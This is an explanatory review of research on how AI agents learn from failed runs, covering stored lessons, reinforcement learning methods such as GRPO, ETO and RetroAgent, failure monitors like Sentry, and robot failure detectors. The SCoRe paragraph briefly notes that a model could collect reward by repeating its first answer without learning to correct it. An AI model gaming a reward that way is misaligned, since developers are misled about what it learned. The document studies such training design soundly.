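The software first builds a bank of cases. A model gets up to three attempts at each training task, and the software discards tasks that the model solves on the first attempt. If a later attempt succeeds, the software stores the failed attempt, the reflection on it and the corrected solution. If all three fail, it stores the last failed attempt and the reflection on it. For competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B produced 1,359 repaired cases and 1,374 unrepaired ones.

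For each training task, the software then finds the five most similar cases of each kind and samples one from each five. The probability of choosing case $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/0.1}}$$

where $s_i$ is its similarity to the current task. A case with a similarity of 0.8 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.7. The model reads this pair of cases and lists up to six mistakes that someone might make on the current task. If the task is to find the value of a polynomial at −2, for example, the list might warn against substituting 2 or getting the sign of a power wrong.

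Shen and colleagues use these lists to train a copy of the model to serve as the memory. The copy learns to list likely mistakes from a task and a pair of cases. When a new task arrives, the software samples eight pairs, and the memory model writes a list for each. The original model receives the first list before its first attempt. If it fails, it receives the next list along with its reflections so far. The retrieved cases don't take up space in its context during these attempts, because only the memory model receives them.

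The closest comparison is with ParamMem, whose trained model is given only the task, not the retrieved cases. With Qwen3-8B, CoMem scored 1 to 3 points higher than ParamMem on all five benchmarks. The largest difference was on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where CoMem's accuracy was 59.7% and ParamMem's was 56.4%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, CoMem did better on three benchmarks, tied on one, and scored 2 points lower on a set of questions that require several facts.

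Reading different cases also made the warnings more varied, as Shen and colleagues intended, but varied warnings can still be wrong. When choosing lists for training, they kept those with specific warnings and removed generic ones, but this wasn't a test of whether the predicted mistakes were real. The solver could make up to five attempts in each of two stages, so the accuracy figures don't show how much the warnings help on a first attempt.

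### Learning while working

In the main Gaia2 test, the agent collected all its lessons before using any of them. An agent at work would have to use its lessons while still collecting new ones. When Allard and colleagues let the agent use its growing memory in this way, its success on the source tasks rose from 42.0% to 44.6% on execution and from 53.8% to 59.9% on search. But the resulting lessons were less useful in the two new universes, where average success was 50.7%, compared with 56.1% when the agent collected all its lessons first.

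Allard and colleagues suggest that the early lessons prevented the most basic mistakes, so the agent had fewer chances to write useful lessons about them. An agent is likely to make those same mistakes on a new task. The later lessons may also have depended on guidance the agent was already following.

Outside a benchmark, an agent may have to guess whether it succeeded. When Allard and colleagues removed the outcome signal, the agent judged its runs correctly only 70% of the time, and average success fell from 56.1% to 51.2%, still above the 48.3% without lessons. The lessons also raised the total cost of the test by 40%, from $15.27 to $21.40, because 20 of them added about 20,000 tokens to the context at every turn.

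The benefit was smaller in simulated customer service. On τ²-bench, which covers airlines, retail and telecoms, lessons raised average success from 36.7% to 38.0%, though success fell slightly in telecoms. There, the agent has to guide a customer who is operating their own device, which Allard and colleagues think makes it harder for a stored lesson to fit the situation.

Some commercial agents keep notes between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file of project instructions at the start of each session, and people can add a rule to it after the agent makes a mistake. The whole file goes into the context, as ExpeL's list does, so every extra rule takes up space on every task. None of the experiments above measured how such a file affects a product's everyday users.

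## How are failures trained into the model itself?

Models are usually trained on failures through reinforcement learning, which makes the actions in failed runs less likely and those in successful runs more likely. It only works if the agent sometimes succeeds, and it doesn't show the model which action was wrong or what would have been better. Newer methods provide some of this information by pairing failed runs with successful ones, or by having the model write reflections during training. They usually score higher than plain reinforcement learning on benchmarks, though the reflections account for only part of the gain.

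### What reinforcement learning does with a failed run

Many of these methods use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run gets a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then compares each run with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for run $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so that one lucky run doesn't change the model too much.

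Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, use groups of eight runs. Suppose an agent tries to book a meeting room eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.3307, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.3307} \approx +2.65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.3307} \approx -0.38$$

When one run in eight succeeds, training strongly reinforces that run and weakly discourages each of the seven failures. With seven successes and one failure, the failure would get −2.65 and each success +0.38, so a failure has the most influence when failures are rare.

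If all eight runs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens most often on the tasks an agent finds hardest, so agents learn least from failure on those tasks. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups ($0.99^8$), compared with 66% at a 5% success rate and 6% at 30%.

GRPO also gives every action in a run the same advantage. If a 40-step booking fails because the agent chose the wrong room at step 20, training makes even the sensible steps before that choice slightly less likely. A variant called GiGPO reduces this problem by also comparing actions that different runs took in the same state. If several runs reach the same list of rooms and only the one that picks the largest room succeeds, this comparison raises the advantage of that choice.

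*Role-Agent* builds on GiGPO and changes which tasks the agent practises. After a failed run, the model describes the kind of failure, and the software adds to the training set other tasks that the agent has failed in the same way. In ALFWorld, this produced a list of 11 kinds of failure. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate on ALFWorld was 72.8% with GRPO, 86.7% with GiGPO and 90.9% with *Role-Agent*. The 4.2-point gain over GiGPO can't all be credited to the targeted practice, because the agent also got a bonus for correctly predicting what the environment would return.

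### Relabelling a failure as a success

Developers can train agents on failed runs with hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method that changes the goal after the run to one the agent achieved. If the agent was asked to book room B2 but booked C1, for example, developers could store the run as a successful response to the request "book C1". *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a way to get useful updates from failures when rewards are rare.

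Relabelling only works if the failed run produced something a user might have wanted. A run that ends with a server error, or with an email to the wrong person, has no obvious new goal. Relabelling teaches the agent how to book C1, but not why it booked C1 when the user asked for B2.

### Pairing failed runs with successful ones

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, keep the original goal and add a successful run for comparison. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), works as follows:

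1. Train a model to imitate expert runs.
2. Have the resulting agent attempt each training task once.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert run for the same task, and discard the pair if both got the same reward.
4. Train the model to prefer the better run in each pair, then return to step 2.

Step 4 uses a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For a better run $w$ and a worse run $l$, the loss is

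$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]\right)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before this round of training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model. At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training makes the better run about 150 times more likely and the worse run about 150 times less likely, the bracket rises to 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.31. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of words, so a small average change per word is enough to change it by a factor of 150.

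Song and colleagues mainly trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. The table shows the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new variations | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert runs | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitating expert runs and the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
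| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO scored 4 to 12 points higher than imitation alone, while adding the agent's own successes helped much less. This suggests that the failed runs contributed something the successes didn't. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly in ALFWorld. Song and colleagues attribute this to unstable training with a reward based only on success or failure.

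When Song and colleagues repeated the process, scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and then started to fall. In ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the agent was worse than the original imitator after the second. They think the model overfitted to the tasks and expert runs, which were the same in every round.

ETO also needs a reasonably good starting agent. When Song and colleagues left out the imitation step and compared the model's own WebShop runs with one another, the average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. The model apparently learns very little about how to do the task from a comparison between two poor runs. Training on only the model's best runs raised the reward to 48.4, and adding ETO after that raised it to 51.2.

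Another weakness is that ETO treats a failed run as wrong from its first action. Song and colleagues tried comparing single actions instead, judging each by the final reward of the run that followed. The WebShop score fell to 8.3 with the original training settings and reached 62.8 with gentler ones, which is slightly below the score from imitation alone. They suspect the final reward was too crude a measure of whether a single action was good.

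### Seeing what a different action would have done

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also compares single actions, but uses no rewards. At each step of an expert run, the model proposes a few actions that differ from the expert's, and the software carries them out to see what happens. In one example, a flight-booking agent enters an invalid date and gets an error message.

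They tested two ways to train on these results. The simpler one, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict what the environment will return after each action. The model should learn, for example, that an invalid date leads to an error message. The developers then train it to imitate the expert as usual.

The other way uses reflection. The model sees the results of the expert's action and of its own alternative, and explains why the expert's action was better. If a shopper has a budget of $20, for example, the explanation might point out that a $30 shirt is too expensive. The model then trains to produce both the explanation $c$ and the expert's action $a$ from the state $s$ alone:

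$$L = -\sum \log p_\theta(c, a \mid s)$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Both methods beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. With Llama 3.1 8B, reflection raised the success rate from 54.7% to 68.0% in ScienceWorld, from 47.3% to 58.2% in WebShop, and from 17.2% to 32.2% on a travel-planning benchmark. The smallest gains were less than 1 point.

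Predicting the environment's response worked nearly as well as reflection, so the written explanations were not essential. Reflection did better in 13 of the 24 combinations, prediction did better in 9, and they tied in 2. Reflection was clearly better in travel planning, where the agent must satisfy several constraints at once.

Explanations seem to help only if the model has seen what the actions lead to. In another test, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. Training on these explanations reduced Llama's WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%, perhaps because some of them contained invented facts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried DPO, with the expert's action as the preferred one and the model's alternatives as the rejected ones. Training soon collapsed, but the best version saved before then had raised success to 53.1%. Song and colleagues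 had found similar instability when using DPO on single actions.

Failure is hard to define in this method too, because an action that differs from the expert's may be just as good. Reflection worked best with two to four alternatives per step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that with many more, some also led to success, which made the contrast with the expert less useful.

Training on early experience also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. In WebShop, ALFWorld and a search task, GRPO reached higher final scores when it started from these models than from models trained only by imitation, and it did worst from an untrained model. Part of the reason may be that GRPO compares attempts within a group, and an untrained model fails so often that many groups contain no success to learn from.

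### Rewarding a reflection by what follows it

Nobody checks whether the explanations in Early Experience improve the model's next attempt. Two other methods use the next attempt as the test.

SCoRe (2024) trains a model to revise its own answers without being told whether they are right. The model answers a question twice and gets a reward if the second answer is correct, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse. A model could get most of this reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it, without learning to correct mistakes. SCoRe therefore starts with a stage that improves the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written.

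*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer. If the model fails, it writes a reflection and tries again with the reflection in its context. If the retry succeeds, training rewards only the words of the reflection, not the new answer. This is meant to make the model better at writing useful reflections in general, rather than teach it the solution to one task.

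A retry can succeed even when the reflection didn't help, so training has to average over many retries to tell useful reflections from luck.

### Learning to succeed without the reflection

An agent trained to write better reflections still has to fail before it can use one. In Experiential Reinforcement Learning, Shi and colleagues add a step that trains the model to get the task right on its first attempt. The method has the same abbreviation, ERL, as Allard and colleagues' Experiential Reflective Learning, which stores written lessons and doesn't change the weights. It works like this:

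1. The model attempts a task, then receives a reward and some written feedback.
2. If the reward is too low, the model writes a reflection. It can see its attempt, the feedback, and earlier reflections that led to success.
3. The model tries again with the task and the new reflection in its context.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model based on both attempts and the reflection, which gets the same reward as the second attempt.
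5. If the second attempt succeeds, the model trains to reproduce it from the task alone.

The loss for the last step is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(r_2 > 0)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_2$ is the second attempt and $r_2$ is its reward. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(r_2 > 0)$ is 1 if the reward is positive and 0 otherwise, so the model imitates only attempts that earned something. The reflection doesn't appear in the formula. In the room booking, the agent might write 2026-10-14 on its second attempt because its reflection gave the required format. Training would then make it more likely to write the date that way when it sees only the request.

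But if the second attempt succeeded because the reflection included the fact that C1 was free on the 14th, the same step would train the model to guess C1.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA with a search tool and on two grid games. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it must push boxes onto targets. They didn't give the agent the rules of either game. The table compares the method's final reward with that of ordinary GRPO, on a scale from 0 to 1.

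| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | Without memory of earlier reflections | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

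The full method beat GRPO every time, and its most striking result was Qwen's rise from 0.06 to 0.87 in Sokoban. But most of that rise didn't require a reflection. In the last column, the model received only its failed attempt and a general instruction to do better, and still reached 0.59. The second attempt and the final training step therefore seem to account for 0.53 of the gain, and the reflection for the other 0.28. Olmo's gain in Sokoban was much smaller, and nearly all of it depended on the reflection.

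The version without reflection is an imperfect control because it also puts the failed attempt back into the context, whereas in the full method the second attempt depends only on the task and the reflection. The anchoring that Verma found in small coding models might explain why Qwen scored only 0.60 in FrozenLake without reflection, well below GRPO's 0.86. A version in which the second attempt had neither the reflection nor the failed attempt in its context would have separated the two effects.

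The memory of earlier reflections made little difference in most cases, and Olmo did slightly better in Sokoban without it. Shi and colleagues suggest that when a model reflects poorly, the memory can preserve its early mistakes and make them harder to correct.

### Rewarding progress and keeping the lessons

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, use reflection to produce both a reward and a written lesson. After each run, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, judges whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson. The estimate adds a bonus to the reward:

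$$R_{\text{bonus}} = \max(\phi - \Phi,\ 0)$$

Here $\phi$ is the estimated share of the task that the agent completed, and $\Phi$ is its best success rate so far in any group of runs on that task. If its best group had two successes in eight runs, $\Phi$ is 0.25, and a failed run that completed 60% of the task would get a bonus of 0.35. The bonus becomes harder to earn as the agent improves. Because failed runs can get different bonuses, the agent can still learn from a group in which all eight runs fail.

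The lessons go into a memory. In each group, half the runs receive stored lessons and the other half don't, so the agent keeps trying approaches that the lessons don't suggest. Like MemRL, the software chooses lessons by similarity and past success, but it adds a bonus for lessons that it has seldom used:

$$S_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha)\left(u_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity and $u_i$ is a running average of the agent's success with the lesson. The square root is the bonus, which depends on $n_i$, the number of times the software has retrieved this lesson, and $N$, the total number of retrievals. With $N = 1{,}000$, a lesson used 5 times gets a bonus of 1.18 and one used 15 times gets 0.68. The 0.5 gap is half the range of $u_i$, so the software tends to rotate through the lessons.

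RetroAgent has two versions. In one, the model reflects using a prompt that includes the actual outcome and a contrasting earlier run. In the other, the model sees only its latest run, and reinforcement learning also rewards it for correctly judging whether that run succeeded. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three rounds of training and testing.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
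|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| RetroAgent, prompted reflection | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| RetroAgent, trained reflection | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

RetroAgent's best version is 15.4 points ahead of GRPO in WebShop, but half of that lead comes from a change unrelated to reflection. Zhang, Liu and colleagues changed how they add up the reward over the steps of a run, so that the total depends on the run's length as well as its outcome. This change alone raised GRPO from 66.9% to 74.7%. Adding the progress bonus raised it to 79.7%, while adding lessons instead raised it to 78.6%. The version that used prompted reflection with both reached 78.9%, so adding lessons didn't improve on the bonus alone.

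Success depended heavily on how the software chose lessons. When it used only similarity, average success was 70.1%, lower than with no lessons. When it also considered each lesson's past success, the average was 69.5%. Only the version with the bonus for seldom-used lessons beat training without lessons. These averages are noisy, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 8.7 points for the two weaker versions, but they suggest that variety may matter more than finding the lesson with the best record.

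Zhang, Liu and colleagues then removed the lessons after training to see how much the model had absorbed into its weights. The success rate in WebShop fell from 82.3% to 77.1% with trained reflection, and from 78.9% to 76.8% with prompted reflection. They call these drops minor and conclude that the model had largely internalised the feedback. However, both results were only about 2 points above the 74.7% that GRPO reached with the new way of adding up rewards, so the trained agent still depended on the lessons for much of what reflection had added.

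The version with both reflection training and a second run to compare judged its runs most accurately, but it succeeded in only 77.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 82.3% for the version that reflected on one run at a time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to infer the outcome from differences between the two runs, without getting better at judging a single run.

The advantage of trained reflection also depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, trained reflection did better than prompted reflection in WebShop (80.5% vs. 71.9%) but much worse in Sokoban (24.5% vs. 39.1%).

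### Training on broken tools

Most training environments have tools that work reliably, so agents get little practice with timeouts and service errors. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) add such failures deliberately. They ran agents on nine existing benchmarks, collected 24,510 error messages, and sorted them into eight groups. They then built 557 simulated environments based on real online tools, and sometimes replaced a tool's response with a suitable kind of error.

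Nine language models attempted tasks in these environments. Another model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote 1,170 "reflection skills", each of which describes a bad pattern and how to recover from it. Dong and colleagues used these skills to create three kinds of training example:

- The software returns to the first wrong step in a failed run, and the model continues with the skill in its context.
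- The model starts the task again from the beginning with the skill.
- A simulated user turns the skill into a correction, such as "that's the wrong room", and the model responds to it.

An example was kept only if a program confirmed that the new run succeeded. The skill was removed from the stored context, so the model had to learn to recover without seeing it. The simulated user's correction stayed, because a real user might write one.

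The last stage is reinforcement learning with some faulty tools. The model acts without the skills, but the software also calculates how likely each word of its actions would have been if it had seen the relevant ones. The weight for each word is

$$\gamma = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_{\text{with skill}}}{p_{\text{without skill}}}\right)$$

Suppose the skill explains a date format and makes the first part of the correct date three times as likely. With $\beta = 1$, that part's weight is 0.75. If the skill makes another word half as likely, that word's weight is 0.33. Training reinforces words with higher weights more strongly, so the model gets feedback on individual words, whereas the group-relative advantage is the same for every word in a run.

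Agent-Reflex raised the average score of Qwen3-8B on five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6. The same model using Reflexion scored 44.7, and the best of the other trained agents scored 53.6, although Dong and colleagues had to reproduce that agent. On AgentNoiseBench, where tools and users are unreliable, Agent-Reflex scored 29.1, compared with 25.9 for NoisyAgent, which trains with faulty tools but without reflection skills.

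Dong and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time. On the customer-service half of AgentNoiseBench, the full method scored 45.9. The score fell to 41.3 without the examples that continue from a wrong step, to 42.4 without the fresh starts, to 43.0 without the user corrections, and to 43.7 without the word-level feedback. The examples that continue from a wrong step seem to be the most useful kind, though removing any kind of example also leaves the model with less training data.

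### Extra computing and narrow tests

Reflection during training uses extra computation, and the comparisons account for it in different ways. Early Experience gave its new methods the same number of training steps as imitation, but they also required running alternative actions and, for reflection, generating explanations. Shi and colleagues gave GRPO ten runs per task and their own method five first attempts and up to five second attempts, not counting the reflections or the extra training step. Their method also stayed ahead when they compared the two by hours of training, so extra computation probably doesn't explain its lead.

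RetroAgent took longer in total to train than GRPO, but it reached GRPO's best WebShop score in 46% less time with prompted reflection and 32% less with trained reflection. Agent-Reflex is the hardest to compare fairly because its 8-billion-parameter agent learned from the successes and failures of nine models, the largest of which had 284 billion parameters. Its score therefore doesn't show how much an agent could learn from its own failures alone.

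The tests are also narrow. Apart from Agent-Reflex, these methods mostly trained and tested agents on the same kind of task, in simulations where a program could check the result. RetroAgent's Sokoban training used six-by-six boards with two boxes. Shi and colleagues' largest gain came in a game whose rules the agent had to discover, which is where a written account of past mistakes should be most useful. On HotpotQA, where the agent received a description of its tools, the gains were only 0.11 and 0.03. An agent that can read the documentation for a booking system may therefore gain less from this kind of training than the Sokoban results suggest.

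Most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on WebArena and found that both their methods still beat imitation. These experiments don't test whether current frontier models, which start with far more knowledge of tools and their errors, would gain as much.

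## Can past failures change what an agent notices?

Past failures can help an agent notice trouble in two ways. Software can watch the agent and remind it of a past lesson when a run starts to go wrong, or developers can train a model on past runs to recognise the signs of failure. Both methods have raised success rates in tests, mostly with agents that fail often. With an agent that usually succeeds, the harm from false alarms can outweigh the benefit of correct warnings.

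### Why lessons can distract an agent

In the forty-step room booking, the lesson "take room sizes from the booking system" would have helped at step 12, when the agent saw the correct number of seats, or at step 20, when it booked the room. Most systems that store lessons retrieve them at the start of a task, so the agent would have had this advice in its context for all forty steps, including while it sent invitations.

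*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint, argues that lessons from past failures can do harm when the agent sees them at the wrong time. "Broaden the search if it keeps returning nothing relevant" is good advice during a failing search, but at any other time the agent has to work out that it doesn't apply. In one WebShop task, an agent had three rules of this kind from ACE, which keeps a growing playbook of lessons. The agent found a product that matched the request, but it kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

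When Ji and colleagues then removed the lessons about failures from ACE's playbook, the agent's average reward on WebShop rose from 0.335 to 0.391. On Mind2Web Replay, where an agent must reproduce the steps people took on recorded websites, the share of steps it completed rose from 0.562 to 0.643. Removing lessons also shortens the context, which may explain part of the gain.

Another test gave two agents the same playbook and varied only the timing of its lessons. Both agents received relevant lessons whenever they got into trouble, but one also had the whole playbook in its context throughout. That agent scored lower, with 0.296 against 0.364 on WebShop and 0.599 against 0.651 on Mind2Web Replay.

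Fixed warnings have a different weakness, since they can appear even when an agent is acting correctly. A monitor called AgentGuard warns an agent when its actions stop changing the page. The warning got one agent out of a search loop. In a later task, it appeared while the agent was correctly choosing product options, which don't change the page either. The agent left the page, lost its choices, and bought the product without them.

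### How Sentry diagnoses a failure and checks the recovery

Sentry runs alongside the agent and keeps its lessons in a separate playbook. It works like this:

1. Sentry checks whether the agent's next action has a valid format. If not, it asks the agent for a corrected action.
2. If the format is valid, a model reads the action and the last five cycles of reasoning, action and observation. It looks for a lack of progress, such as looping, planning without acting, or exploring for too long. It also looks for poor reasoning, such as invented facts or an action that contradicts the agent's own plan.
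3. If the model finds a problem, it labels it and cites the evidence. Sentry then gives the agent this diagnosis and up to five lessons about similar problems. If it finds no problem, the agent sees no lessons.
4. After ten more cycles, the model judges whether the agent has stopped the failing behaviour and returned to useful work. It can't see the task's reward.
5. If the agent has recovered, the model writes a new lesson that describes the warning sign and the repair. If not, Sentry stores nothing.

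One lesson from WebShop is to buy a product that meets the firm requirements once the purchase button is visible, instead of searching further.

The check in step 4 keeps failed repairs from becoming advice. Without it, the average WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.343. But the check makes mistakes, so some bad repairs probably still enter the playbook. Two members of the research team judged 99 recoveries without seeing the model's verdicts, and their consensus matched the model's in 81.8% of cases.

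Sentry learns how to respond to problems but not how to detect new ones, because its instructions for detecting failures stay the same. It could easily miss the mistake in the room booking because, by step 20, the seat count from step 12 is no longer among the last five cycles. A longer window might help, but with 15 cycles, Sentry intervened more often on WebShop and the average reward fell to 0.384.

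### Where Sentry's gains come from

In the main comparison of memory methods, each method collected lessons from 50 tasks and was then tested on 50 others, during which it could keep learning. Qwen3.5-9B was both the agent and Sentry's monitor.

| Method | WebShop, average reward | Mind2Web Replay, share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Reflexion | 0.295 | 0.531 |
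| ACE | 0.335 | 0.562 |
| Sentry | 0.495 | 0.729 |
| ACE and Sentry together | 0.555 | 0.789 |

ACE and Sentry did best together, so general advice at the start of a task can still be useful alongside warnings during it.

In a separate test on 100 WebShop tasks, Sentry started with an empty playbook and raised the average reward from 0.170 to 0.468. Correcting badly formatted actions, which has little to do with learning from failure, was enough to reach 0.272. With all of Sentry's repairs but no stored lessons, the agent reached 0.295, so the lessons account for more than half of the total gain.

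The agent earned the higher reward mostly by buying something more often. It made a purchase in 23 tasks without Sentry and 79 with it, but perfect purchases only rose from 6 to 14. The average reward per purchase fell from about 0.74 to 0.59. WebShop gives partial credit for imperfect purchases, whereas a real customer might prefer that the agent bought nothing.

Mind2Web Replay is also an unusually favourable test because it rejects any action that differs from the recorded one, gives feedback based on the correct answer, and lets the agent try again. A real website often accepts a wrong action without showing an error.

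Across four benchmarks, Sentry used 54% more tokens than the agent alone. It added 7 seconds to the average WebShop task but saved 46 seconds on AppWorld, probably because the agent spent less time stuck in loops.

### Estimating the chance of success

*Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, first posted November 2024) describes an agent that estimates its chance of success before it acts, whereas Sentry waits for a problem to appear.

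In the version built on a language model, the model writes five possible continuations of the run at each step. A small network estimates how likely each one is to lead to success, and the agent takes the first action of the best one. The network learns from past runs, which the software cuts into stretches of four actions and labels with the final outcome. Its loss is

$$L = -\left[y \log \hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\right]$$

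where $y$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $\hat{y}$ is the network's estimate. If the network gives a 90% chance of success to a stretch from a failed run, the loss is 2.3, compared with 0.1 if the run succeeded. Failures therefore make the network less confident in similar situations. But every stretch of a failed run gets the same label, including the sensible ones.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Once it had the bowl, the network scored going to the sink at 0.87 and picking up the bowl again at 0.63 and 0.64. An agent using Reflexion tried to pick up the bowl a second time and never recovered.

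Valiente and Pilly tested MUSE on 134 ALFWorld tasks in new rooms. It succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 45% for Reflexion and 35% for ReAct. After five practice attempts at each task, MUSE reached 90% and Reflexion 51%, while ReAct stayed at 35%.

Most of this lead is probably better explained by extra training than by self-assessment. Valiente and Pilly also trained MUSE's language model on successful runs from 140 household tasks. MUSE was already far ahead before practice, when the network's AUROC was only 0.66. AUROC measures how often the network scores a success higher than a failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Practice raised the AUROC to 0.93 but raised the success rate by only 6 points, and Reflexion gained just as much without the network.

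Their other experiment is a cleaner test. They added self-assessment to Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning agent that learns to predict its environment and plans by imagining what will happen. The agent trained on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, then had 20 attempts at each of ten new tasks, such as sliding a plate or unplugging a peg. As it imagined the next ten steps, it adjusted its internal state $s$ to increase the predicted chance of success:

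$$s \leftarrow s + \beta \nabla_s \sum_{i=1}^{5}\psi_i(s)$$

The five values $\psi_i$ are predictions of success within different time limits. The gradient $\nabla_s$ gives the direction in which their sum rises fastest, and $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The agent then chooses its action based on the adjusted state.

MUSE solved 7 of the 10 new tasks and ordinary Dreamer-v3 solved none, even though both used the same architecture and training settings. But unlike Dreamer-v3, MUSE also received a signal during training that showed whether it had succeeded at each task.

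### Robots that check their own work

For a robot, noticing a failure often means seeing that an object isn't where it should be. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turned a robot's sensor data into a written summary and used a language model to explain what had gone wrong. A planner then used the explanation to correct the failure.

Collecting real robot failures is slow and sometimes dangerous, although near-failures could add examples. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) instead created failures by altering successful runs in a simulator, for example by stopping the gripper from closing or making it drop the object. They used 49,000 examples to train a model that judges whether a step succeeded and explains any failure. On real robot failures, its judgments were correct 64.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt. Using AHA instead of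 GPT-4 models raised success rates by an average of 21.4 percentage points across three robotics systems. The gains ranged from 5 points in one system to 36.7 in another, where each of three tasks had only ten trials.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, combined simulated failures with failures made from recordings of real robots. To make the latter, they took recordings of successful runs and either changed the instructions so that they no longer matched the recording, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. Simulated failures alone didn't transfer well. On RoboVQA, one of three real-world benchmarks, training on them reduced the model's accuracy from 75% to 66%, while training on both kinds raised it to 85%.

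Guardian compares images from before and after each part of a task to judge whether that part succeeded. Its accuracy on the three benchmarks was 77% to 86%, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-4o. These scores aren't comparable with AHA's. On the RoboFail benchmark, GPT-4o scored about 55% in the AHA experiments and 80% in the Guardian ones, so the test conditions must have differed.

Pacaud and colleagues then put Guardian into a robot system that could revise its plan or retry up to three times when Guardian reported a failure. In simulation, the success rate rose from 45% to 54%. They also tested a real robot arm on packing food, arranging fruit and stacking cups. In half the runs, a person moved or swapped an object while the robot was working. The table shows the total successes across the three tasks.

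| Failure detector | Normal runs | Runs with a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model before failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Before it was trained on failures, the detector helped a lot when someone disturbed the robot but made the robot perform worse in normal runs. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the harm to the detector being poor at telling success from failure. After training on failures, it was useful in both conditions.

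### Missed warnings and false alarms

A detector can miss a failure or interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Suppose a cautious monitor warns the agent in 80% of failing runs and 10% of good ones, while a sensitive one warns it in all failing runs and 30% of good ones. Half of the correct warnings rescue a failing run, and a third of the false alarms ruin a good one. The table shows the results over 100 tasks.

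| Failures without a monitor | Monitor | Runs rescued | Runs ruined | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cautious | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 10 | Sensitive | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| 70 | Cautious | 28 | 1 | +27 |
| 70 | Sensitive | 35 | 3 | +32 |
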